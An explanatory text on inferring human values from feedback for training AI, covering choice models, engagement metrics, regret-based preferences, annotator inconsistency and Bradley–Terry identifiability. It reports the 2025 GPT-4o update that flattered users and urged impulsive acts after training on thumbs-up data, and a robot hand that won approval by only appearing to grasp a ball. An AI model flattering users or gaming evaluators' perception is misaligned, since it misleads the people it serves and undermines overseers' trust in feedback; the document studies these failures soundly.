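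An edit shows both what was wrong and how to fix it, as when the woman adds a line about the pharmacist and leaves the length alone. But editing takes effort, so text that she leaves untouched may be good or just good enough. A conversational reply such as "shorter, please" is nearly as specific and takes her no extra effort. Silence is harder to interpret, because users close the app both when they have what they need and when they give up.

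Engagement, which includes clicks, reading time and session length, is the most plentiful signal and needs the most interpretation. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of position bias, the tendency to click search results near the top of the page even when lower ones are better. Suppose that in 100 searches the top result gets 30 clicks and the third gets 15. If eye-tracking shows that 90 users looked at the top result and only 30 looked at the third, then the third result was better despite getting fewer clicks, because 50% of the users who saw it clicked it, compared with 33% for the top result.

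### Why every inference needs a choice model

That correction needs an assumption about how people read a page. Interpreting any feedback needs a similar assumption, because feedback records only what people did, which depends both on what they value and on how they get from values to behaviour. If the short answer always appeared on the left, the woman's 18 choices out of 20 would fit either a taste for short, cautious answers or a habit of tapping on the left. An investigator who declines to use a choice model still makes an assumption of this kind, because reading the woman's choices as preferences assumes that she chooses what she prefers.

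Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues call this the inversion problem. They compare it to sonar, which records only how long a sound takes to return. Just as a submarine's crew needs physics to turn that time into a distance, someone with behavioural data needs psychology to infer a mental state. Their main example, a "smart" pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats, resembles Milli's case of the tempting crisps. The owner used to buy small bags to limit himself, but because he finishes every bag, the pantry orders larger ones. More data would only improve its predictions of what he eats.

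They also describe an audit of Facebook. The main feed's algorithm ranked posts by friends of another race lower for American users, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India, even after the researchers controlled for how interested users were in the content. Users said they valued both groups' posts about equally, though they may have given the answer they wished were true. The algorithm that suggests new friends, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias, which supports the explanation that people scroll almost automatically and the algorithm learned from that behavior.

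Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues suggest comparing signals that differ in how automatic they are, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end. Where the two diverge, the clicks are probably a poor guide to preference. A platform can also survey a small sample of users, learn how clicks relate to what those users say they want, and apply the result to everyone else. Both methods still require theory, because even the most deliberate recorded signal may be partly automatic, and only a model can estimate what a fully deliberate choice would have been.

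In daily life, people infer what others like from what they choose. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who chooses a boxed lunch with an aubergine sandwich and a biscuit. If hers was the only box with a biscuit, an onlooker would hesitate to conclude that she likes aubergine. In the paper's model, the value of an option is the sum of the values of its contents, the chooser is noisily rational, and the onlooker uses Bayes' rule to infer how much the chooser values each item.

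In a worked example, each sweet has a 40% chance of being worth 2 to the chooser and is otherwise worth 1. If she picks sweet X over one other sweet, the probability that X is worth 2 rises to 51%. If she picks it over two others, it rises to 56%. If every bag on offer contains X, the probability stays at 40% whichever bag she chooses.

Jern and colleagues asked 85 students to sort 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked X. The model's order matched the students' average order almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.98. When the options were electric shocks, the correlation was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on how the model compared choosers. A simpler rule, which ranked choices only by how likely they would be if the chooser liked X best, had a correlation of −0.51 for sweets. It treated taking the only bag on offer as strong evidence of liking X, although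 anyone would have taken it. In another experiment, 160 people compared pairs of choosers, and their average judgement agreed with the model in all eight conditions.

The choosers were hypothetical, so these results show how people infer preferences, not whether they infer them correctly. The exact formula for noise in a choice model may matter little, since replacing it with another standard one changed the correlation for sweets only from 0.98 to 0.97. Assumptions about what a person is trying to do can matter far more.

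### How longer sessions can mean lower welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user of an online platform as two decision-makers. System 2 is thoughtful and looks ahead, while system 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. The paper counts system 2's welfare as the user's real welfare.

1. System 2 decides whether to open the app, and does so only if it expects to gain.
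2. Each item is worth v to system 2 on average while its interest lasts, and costs W in time that the user could have spent elsewhere. After each item, its interest continues with probability q. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average.
3. Each item also appeals to system 1 with probability p, and the user then moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Once system 2 has had enough, she therefore stays for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing.

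Adding up the two phases gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants five items on average. The platform then makes its content more "moreish", which means p rises and nothing else changes.

| p | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

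As p rises from 0 to 0.8, sessions become 80% longer and her welfare falls by 80%. Sessions are longest, at 10 items, when p reaches 5/6, at which point her welfare is zero. If p rises any further, she quits. A platform that measured only session length would see steady improvement and have no warning before she quit.

The choice model determines how the platform interprets the nine-item session. If the platform assumes that p is 0, it concludes that she now stays interested for nine items and gains 9 from them. That would be correct if better content had raised q to 8/9. Her welfare could therefore be 9 or 1 for the same session length, and the platform can't tell which from her behaviour during the session.

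Engagement sometimes rises with welfare, however. Suppose moreish content is also more valuable, with v equal to 2 + 0.8p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens sessions from five items to six and raises welfare from 5 to 6. Raising p further to 0.8 lengthens sessions to nine items but lowers welfare to 4.2. Whether longer sessions indicate higher welfare therefore depends on how moreish the platform's content already is, which the platform would have to learn from other evidence, such as a survey. The user's decision to open the app is also better evidence than the time she spends in it, because in this model only system 2 makes that decision.

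The model is theoretical, and real users don't divide neatly into two systems. But the platform's only goal in the model is to make its users happy, so misreading their behaviour can cause the failure even without a profit motive.

### Preferences based on summed reward or on regret

People give comparisons on purpose, which makes them look safer than clicks, but they too depend on the choice model when people compare sequences of actions. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, had people watch pairs of short clips of a delivery van and say which they preferred. Most earlier work assumes that people favour the clip with the higher summed reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people favour the clip with less regret, which measures how far the van falls short of the best possible driving. When actions have certain results,

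regret = V(start) − [summed reward + V(end)]

where V is the total reward that the best possible driving would earn from that point on.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and two vans start four steps from their destination. The first drives two steps towards it and the second drives two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first van has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and the second has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. Applying the logistic function to the difference gives a 98% chance that people prefer the first van. An observer who assumed that people compare summed rewards would need another explanation for this preference, perhaps that people like the roads near the destination.

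Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare behaviour by summed reward, even unlimited comparisons can fail to show which behaviour is best. In one example, a safe action earns 0, and a gamble has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. People who always prefer the higher sum rank a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Their choices therefore don't show whether the prize exceeds 10, which it must for the gamble to be worth taking. People who judge by regret would prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and the safe action when the prize is 9. The proof for this case needs perfectly consistent choices, because the frequency of lapses could be used to infer something about the size of the prize.

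To test the two models on real people, Knox and colleagues taught participants the rewards in the van game and kept 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model predicted these preferences better, and the reward functions learned with it produced better driving. The result is encouraging for the regret model, but the participants knew the rewards, and bad driving in the game is easy to spot. Someone without medical training may not be able to tell whether an assistant's medical advice was the right next step.

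In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit the assumed model. They kept the rewards the same and varied what people saw or learned before choosing.

- **Showing the numbers.** In an experiment with 124 people, displaying each clip's summed reward or regret moved preferences towards the displayed quantity. This isn't practical in real use, since computing the numbers requires already knowing the reward.
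- **Training.** Teaching people to calculate either quantity also worked, with 10 people in each group. When people then judged a different game, the training in summed reward carried over but the training in regret did not, possibly because it had tired them.
- **Rewording the question.** With nine people in each group, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards summed reward, compared with "Which path do you prefer?". "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced only a small, non-significant shift towards regret.

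In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question meant to favour a third model instead moved people's preferences significantly towards the regret model. The reward functions learned from the altered preferences were usually better. In one exception, training people in summed reward made their preferences fit that model more closely but made the learned reward functions worse, so answers can fit a choice model well and still lack the information the investigator needs.

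The groups were small, but the wording experiment matters for value inference because one sentence on the screen changed the preferences of people who had learned the same rewards. People asked which behavior shows better decision-making are judging skill, and an investigator who took their answers to show what they like would misinterpret them. In most RLHF for language models, people compare single answers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the two models mostly coincide in that case. The choice of model matters more when people compare longer conversations or the work of AI agents.

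### What the evaluator believed

People can also be mistaken about what they are judging. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball and appeared to hold it. Taken at face value, their feedback rewards hovering in front of the ball, but an observer who knew they believed the hand was holding it would conclude that they value grasping.

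Lang and Forré therefore model a rating as a sum over features. Each term is the evaluator's belief about how strongly a feature is present, multiplied by how much she values it. Suppose a programmer values working code at 3 and a security flaw at −5. She sees a working program but doesn't notice its security flaw, so she rates it 3. An observer who sees the flaw and assumes that she does too will conclude that she doesn't mind security flaws, while one who instead models her beliefs will conclude only that she values working code, since her rating contains no information about how she values flaws. If she then notices a flaw in another working program and rates it −2, the second observer can work out that she values a security flaw at −5.

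They prove that an observer who knows the evaluator's beliefs can fully recover her values if the features she believes she has seen across all the examples cover the combinations that can occur. She can be wrong about some of the examples. By the same reasoning, if the woman with the medical questions avoids long answers because she distrusts them, her choices are evidence that she values accuracy.

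The difficulty is finding out what people believed. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine tried to infer from people's behaviour what they believed about how their actions work. In two experiments, Baker and colleagues (2017) found that a planning model that includes beliefs closely matched how people judge others' minds. These results make belief models plausible, but Lang and Forré's own contribution is theoretical. They suggest that large AI models could approximate the evaluator's concepts and beliefs, and leave testing this to future work.

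### What thumbs-up data rewarded in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. An angry user who is told she is right may well give a thumbs up, which shows that the answer pleased her at that moment. To read the thumbs up as a sign of lasting value, we must also assume that what pleases her now is what she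 would want on reflection, and that she can tell good advice from bad. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. A test that relies on the same kind of feedback as the training can't show when users are rewarding the wrong thing.

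OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up data, and the company calls its own explanation an early assessment. It still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. That reading assumes less and is safer than treating every thumbs up as an endorsement.

### Which signal and choice model to use

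The Bradley–Terry model is a reasonable start for auditing an existing set of comparisons between single answers. The auditor should find out what question the annotators answered and in what order the options appeared. The auditor should also describe the result as what the annotators tended to choose until there is evidence that it reflects what they value.

To personalise an assistant, it's better to collect a few comparisons that separate features which usually occur together, and to ask the user for her reason or show her an inference she can correct. Occasional ratings would show whether she liked either answer in a pair.

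A platform that wants to know whether people are glad they use it should model their behavior in a way that accounts for impulse and position on the page, calibrate that model with a survey, and consider who comes back. It should not rely on session length. When people judge an agent's work over many steps, the investigator should use a regret-based choice model if the question is about the quality of decisions, and a summed-reward model if it is about immediate results. If evaluators can't check the work fully, the investigator should ask what they think the agent did, and include examples with known flaws pointed out.

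When it isn't clear which choice model is right, an investigator can fit two plausible ones to the same feedback. If the woman appears to value caution under both, the conclusion doesn't depend on which of the two is used. If she appears to value caution under one and brevity under the other, the investigator should next collect a signal that can distinguish the models.

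## Checking whether feedback expresses stable preferences

Every choice model assumes that the person had a preference to express. If she had none, a method for inferring values will still infer values from her choices. Suppose a user chooses at random in 20 comparisons between two answers, and an investigator checks the choices against ten independent features, such as length or politeness, that all differ between the answers in every pair. There is a 34% chance that the user will appear to seek or avoid at least one feature in 15 or more of the 20 pairs.

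*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should find out whether responses express preferences before deciding how to combine or model them. RLHF assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling many responses recovers the true signal. Work on disagreement between people with different values has challenged the last assumption. *Position* challenges the first two, drawing on sixty years of survey and decision research.

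### Four kinds of response

A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no view and answers only because the task requires it. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times barely correlated on several issues. Later survey researchers concluded that people without a view answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey sharply changes the spread of answers.

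A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic made the case for this view of preferences in 1995. Some of the evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people choose A over B but rate B higher. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that wording can also change choices. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat preferences in general as constructed, so construction is not a fault in itself, but a different consideration may come to mind first next time. The woman with the medical questions may pick the cautious answer about her mole just after reading about a missed melanoma, and the other answer a week later.

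A measurement artefact comes from the task or the interface. The annotator may have misunderstood the instructions, skipped the answer or left a slider in its starting position. The measurement also fails when annotators interpret a criterion differently, for example when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

A genuine preference reflects the annotator's own values or tastes, though it may not be settled yet. It tends to last, stay the same when the question is reworded, predict what the annotator does, and fit with their related attitudes.

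Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, repair the task when artefacts appear, interpret constructed preferences with caution, and train on genuine preferences. They admit that non-attitudes and artefacts can produce identical ratings, and distinguish them by asking whether the content gives a person anything to have a view about.

### A procedure for checking

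The core of the procedure is to ask the same thing under different conditions and see whether the answer holds.

1. **Repeat some items.** Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in another session, so that people don't answer from memory. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person. With only five repeats, someone who taps at random in a two-way choice will agree with herself at least four times in 19% of cases. With 20 repeats, she will agree at least 16 times in under 1% of cases. This check can't distinguish a missing preference from a real change of mind. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) omits a retest for that reason, since people's sense of whether an AI shares their values changes as they use it.
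2. **Reword some items.** The two versions must mean the same. "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" qualify, but adding "and complete" to a question about accuracy introduces a second criterion. Showing each version to different people needs no extra ratings and reveals whether wording matters on average. To learn whose answers depend on it, the same person has to rate both versions, some days apart. The check is only as good as the judgement that the versions are equivalent.
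3. **Swap the order.** This requires the same pair in both positions. If the woman picks the left-hand answer both times, position probably decided her choice. Randomising positions across different pairs is cheaper and can expose a general habit of tapping on the left, but it can't show which choices the habit affected.
4. **Compare how groups read the criterion.** This requires information about the annotators and several items for each criterion. Differential item functioning analysis matches people from different groups who score similarly overall, then looks for items that they still score differently. If one group gives much lower helpfulness scores to an answer that consoles a worried parent without informing her, the groups may read "helpful" differently. They may also value consolation differently, so the investigator should interview some annotators about what they took the word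 to mean.

It's best to change one thing at a time, because if a preference reverses after two weeks, with new wording and swapped positions, any of those three changes could be the cause. An investigator can also compare related items, such as whether the woman favours caution about mortgages as well as moles. If her answers are inconsistent, she may have no settled position, or the items may involve other values too.

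Repeating a small share of ratings is cheap for a large project. In a task with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. A thorough study, with interviews and a second round of ratings after one or two weeks, raises the cost by at least half.

Passing the first three checks doesn't show that a choice expresses a value, because a person can consistently hold a false belief or interpret "helpful" in an unusual way.

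### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two checks to existing data. For repeats, they used PRISM, a dataset introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, and most of them talked to language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100.

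Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of ratings that one person gave to nearly identical prompts, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 20%. But only 65 of the 136 also had identical answers, so more than half may just show people giving different scores to different answers. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of such pairs. That figure fits a much larger count in their appendix (24,138 of 43,933 pairs, or 55%) better than the 20%.

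They then kept the 44 cases in which a person had rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores 15 to 90 points apart, and sorted these cases by hand.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
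| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | Agreement that a leader of an insurrection can't be a good person | 63, 85 |

All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were sorted as non-attitudes. This only weakly supports the categories, because one sorting criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

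Some of the non-attitudes may be artefacts. Kirk and colleagues found a spike of scores at 50 from people who hadn't moved the slider, and four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print, including the greeting, contain a score of exactly 50. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) describes a safeguard in which the slider starts at a random point and people must click or move it before they can continue. The ratings may also have been made close together in time. After the opening turn, PRISM showed people two answers from the same model side by side, so some of the 44 cases may be identical answers shown together.

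Because Ghafouri and colleagues sorted only inconsistent cases, their results can't show how common each kind is. Kirk and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person received identical answers to the same prompt, whether or not they scored the answers the same. The scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. When different people rated the same answer, the mean difference was 35.4. But most of the identical answers appeared together, so the small differences are better evidence of how precisely people place a slider than of how stable their views are.

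### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) to check whether people's ratings stay stable when a prompt is reworded. In that study, 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Each person rated each prompt once, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of different prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged that three made the same request in different words.

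On those three pairs, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In each of the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be worse, and 8% of responses reversed that order by more than 15 points. One annotator scored a description of children tormenting a cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6.

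One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of those decisions are disputable. Two prompts about reverse-engineering an app were counted as equivalent, although one specifies finding weaknesses without exploiting them and the other asks for detailed steps. Elsewhere in the same analysis, a stated wish to avoid harm counts as a real difference. For the two app prompts, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, and some of them may have noticed the difference. For two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 5% did, but hardly anyone found either question harmful, so large gaps were unlikely.

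### What inconsistency does to the majority verdict

To study the effect on pooled judgements, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each annotator an inconsistency score. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the labels on which three language models agreed. For each person, and each theme in which she had rated at least five prompts, they calculated

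inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of her ratings

A ratio of 1 means an annotator's ratings of prompts about privacy are no more alike than their ratings of randomly chosen prompts. Most people averaged below 1. The scores varied continuously, with no separate cluster of bad annotators, and demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted them.

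The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as less harmful than the more consistent half did, by 13.2 points on average. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall mean by about 6.6 points, but Ghafouri and colleagues give the full 13.2 in their abstract as the shift from filtering out inconsistent annotators.

The abstract also states that filtering flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took their majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two results. Ghafouri and colleagues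 don't report a comparison with removing half the annotators at random. That would probably flip some verdicts too, because Li and colleagues took almost two-thirds of their prompts from the middle of the harm scale.

A more serious problem is that the ratio measures how spread out a person's ratings are, and PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe prompts. Suppose two annotators each apply a fixed threshold, giving 100 to any prompt that crosses it and 0 to the rest. The strict one gives 100 to half of all prompts, including all five about privacy. Her privacy ratings don't vary, so her ratio is 0. The lenient one gives 100 to a fifth of all prompts, including two of the five about privacy, and his ratio is about 1.9. Both are consistent, so the link between inconsistency and leniency may partly reflect where people set their thresholds.

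### Whether variation is just a weak preference

One defense of standard methods is that the Bradley–Terry model allows for inconsistent choices. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, which the model represents as a score difference of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently, but they object that the model doesn't distinguish such a person from someone with no preference, or from someone whose answers depend on wording or position.

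Repeating a comparison won't easily distinguish a weak preference from no preference. A person who picks A 75% of the time gives the same answer twice in 62.5% of cases (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 50% for a person with no preference. Over 20 repeats, that means 12 or 13 matches on average instead of 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. An investigator would have to pool repeats across many people or items.

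Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that some models include a reliability setting for each annotator and an effect for each item, but argue that the four kinds of response need different treatment, which extra noise parameters can't provide. Others might reply that these richer models could account for any pattern of inconsistency. But the models would still need data from the checks, since they can correct for position only if someone has varied it, and for wording only if people have seen the same item in different words. Even a well-estimated score difference of zero is ambiguous, since it fits both someone with no view and someone who finds the answers equally good.

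### Whether to filter people out

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *Position* that variation between annotators is worth preserving for its own sake, as an expression of differing human values, and they distinguish it from errors such as misclicks. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and pure error explained less than a quarter of those disagreements.

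Their argument concerns people who disagree with each other, whereas a repeat check compares a person's answers with her own earlier ones. Someone with unusual but settled values passes it, although a filter that removed people for departing from the majority would exclude her. A repeat check is more likely to exclude people with conflicted values. Someone torn between candour and kindness may reverse herself on the questions that involve both, and an automatic filter would not distinguish her from someone tapping at random. Ghafouri and colleagues' scheme allows for genuine but unsettled preferences, but a researcher has to recognise them from the content.

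Filtering raters by the inconsistency ratio would be riskier than filtering them by repeated ratings. Dropping the less consistent half makes the PluriHarms data stricter, and if the ratio partly measures leniency, the filter removes the views of more lenient raters. Li and colleagues found that the ratings do reflect individual differences. Given 100 of a person's ratings, GPT-4.1 predicted their other 50 with an average error of 20 points, compared with 25 when given group averages. Some of that improvement may come from learning how the person uses the scale.

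Filtering out annotators may also miss the main source of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues modeled the ratio statistically and found that the harm theme accounted for about half of the variance not explained by annotators' traits, while the individual annotator accounted for about a ninth. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by these measures produces a better reward model.

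It therefore makes sense to fix the items first, by leaving out greetings and thanks, rewriting questions whose answers depend on the wording, and offering an "unsure" option. Giving less weight to responses that people reverse is safer than deleting everything those people said. An assistant that has only 20 choices from the woman with the medical questions can't reasonably ask her to repeat them all. It could learn from many users which kinds of question get stable answers, have her repeat two or three of her choices, and ask her why if she reverses any. She might explain that she wanted the short answer about her mole at work and the full one at home.

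## What comparisons can and cannot determine

Even if the woman with the medical questions passes every check for stable preferences, her choices may still fit several accounts of what she values. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together single out one answer. More comparisons of the same kind reduce chance error, but they can't determine a quantity that isn't identifiable.

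### What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers

For each pair of answers that people saw, comparisons directly show how often they chose each one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from these choice probabilities instead of assuming that a hidden score produced them. They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the observed probabilities. If a fraction ω of people chose A over B and the model predicts p, the distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

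ω · log(ω/p) + (1 − ω) · log((1 − ω)/(1 − p))

This is zero when p equals ω and grows as they move apart. The fit minimises its average over all pairs, weighting each pair by how often people saw it. If some set of scores reproduces every choice probability, the fit recovers it given enough data. Otherwise, the fit balances errors across pairs.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a test for whether any set of scores fits the comparisons exactly. If ω is the fraction of the time people choose one option over another, the log-odds, log(ω/(1 − ω)), should equal the difference between the two options' scores. Score differences always add up to zero going from A to B to C and back to A, so the log-odds must too. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 88% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. The log-odds are about 0.4, 2 and 0.4, and the loop adds up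 to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no scores fit exactly. If each pair appeared equally often, the best-fitting scores are 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. B ranks first even though A was chosen 60% of the time against each of the others. If the developer had shown A against B far more often than the other pairs, A would have ranked first, so the scores depend partly on which pairs the developer chose to show.

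More data doesn't remove this kind of error. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues' fitted model was off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when an exact fit existed and 6.6 when none did.

A single score per model can describe real votes well. Xing examined 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 language models, leaving out ties. Loops that no scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from chance alone. The excess is statistically significant but small. The votes also pool many people and prompts, and pooling either could produce loops.

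Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing answers are drawn independently of each other. Each answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its share of the winners to its share of the losers. Suppose answer A makes up 20% of winners and 5% of losers, while B makes up 10% of each. A scores log 4 = 1.39 and B scores 0, so the model predicts that A beats B 80% of the time. This matches the data, where A beats B in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of records and loses to B in 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, so A wins 80% of the records that compare the two. The condition fails if, for example, someone makes each winner by editing the loser. Conversely, any choice probabilities that a Bradley–Terry model can represent could have come from independent draws.

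Scores can fit a dataset of comparisons perfectly even if nobody was asked for a preference. For example, a dataset builder could take every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one. The scores would then describe the two models, so a good fit is not evidence that the scores reflect anyone's values.

### Margin and connectivity

Even when an exact fit exists, the number of comparisons it takes to find it depends partly on the margin, which is the true difference between two answers' scores. An estimate of that difference puts the answers in the right order as long as its error is smaller than the margin. If the margin is 1, people choose the better answer 73% of the time, and about 20 comparisons of that pair are enough for the estimated difference to be twice its standard error. If the margin is 0.2, they choose it 55% of the time, and reaching the same ratio takes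 about 400 comparisons.

The second is connectivity, or how well the comparisons people made cover the differences that matter in later use. Suppose people compare short answers with one another thousands of times, and do the same for long answers, but compare a short answer with a long one only 10 times. The scores within each group will be accurate, but the estimated gap between the groups will depend on those 10 choices. Without them, adding the same number to every short answer's score would not change any prediction about the data. *ResponseRank* (2025) cautions that scores can be meaningfully compared only between answers connected by similar training comparisons.

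Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on prompts from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset had larger margins than SHP, a dataset drawn from Reddit (10.8 against 8.8), but less than a quarter of SHP's connectivity. The model trained on HH-RLHF was also less accurate than the one trained on SHP (74% against 78%), while the model trained on UltraFeedback reached 82%. This is modest support for the theory, since the study used only four datasets and took its correct answers from another reward model. The results do suggest that someone who wants to know how people weigh caution in medical answers should not rely on a large dataset about something else.

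### No fixed zero and no fixed unit

Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. If the woman's scores were −8 and −9 instead of 2 and 1, she would make the same choices but might think both answers were terrible. Any quality that both answers share also cancels, as the goal did for the robot crossing the rug. If she believes a machine shouldn't give medical advice at all, that might lower her score for every answer she sees by 5 points. Because this cancels in every comparison, an investigator could read thousands of her choices without discovering that belief, even though it is her strongest opinion.

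The unit of reward is just as uncertain. In the noisily rational model, the probability that a person chooses one option over another depends on the difference in reward multiplied by η, the person's reliability. A difference of 1 with η at 1, a difference of 2 with η at 0.5, and a difference of 0.25 with η at 4 all predict that the person will choose the higher-reward option 73% of the time. The choices alone therefore can't distinguish someone who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly from someone who cares little but chooses carefully.

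This matters less when the investigator only wants to compare one user's values with each other. If advising a call to a doctor adds 1 point to the user's score for an answer and cutting a hundred words adds 0.5, the advice counts for twice as much whatever η is, as long as η is the same for all her choices. But η may differ between subjects. If she picks the cautious answer 88% of the time in medicine and 73% of the time for mortgages, the differences in score are 2 and 1. She may care about caution twice as much in medicine, or she may find answers about mortgages harder to judge.

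Xing calls a pair "hard because close" when the answers are about equally good, and "hard because hidden" when one answer is much better but the reason is difficult to notice, such as a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph. Both kinds can split people evenly. In the loop of A, B and C, A was the best answer by a clear margin, but its advantage was hard to see, while the smaller advantage of B over C was obvious.

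Hidden differences also take many comparisons to learn about. When attention is low, the information in one comparison falls with the square of attention, so halving attention means collecting about four times as many comparisons. Xing also proves that any rewards can explain the data if the observer assumes people may have a separate habit for each pair, such as a pull towards the more familiar format.

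### Opposite values, opposite rationality

In the same formula, η can be negative. If the cautious answer is worth 1 more to the woman than the bold one and η is 1, she picks the cautious answer 73% of the time. If it is worth 1 less and η is −1, she also picks it 73% of the time, because the product of η and the difference in value is still 1. In the second case, she dislikes caution and tends to choose whatever she likes less.

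Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. For any planner p, they define an opposite planner, −p, that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. The pair (−p, −R) then behaves exactly like (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel. Even an observer who knows what she would do in every situation, as the paper assumes, can't tell the two pairs apart. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

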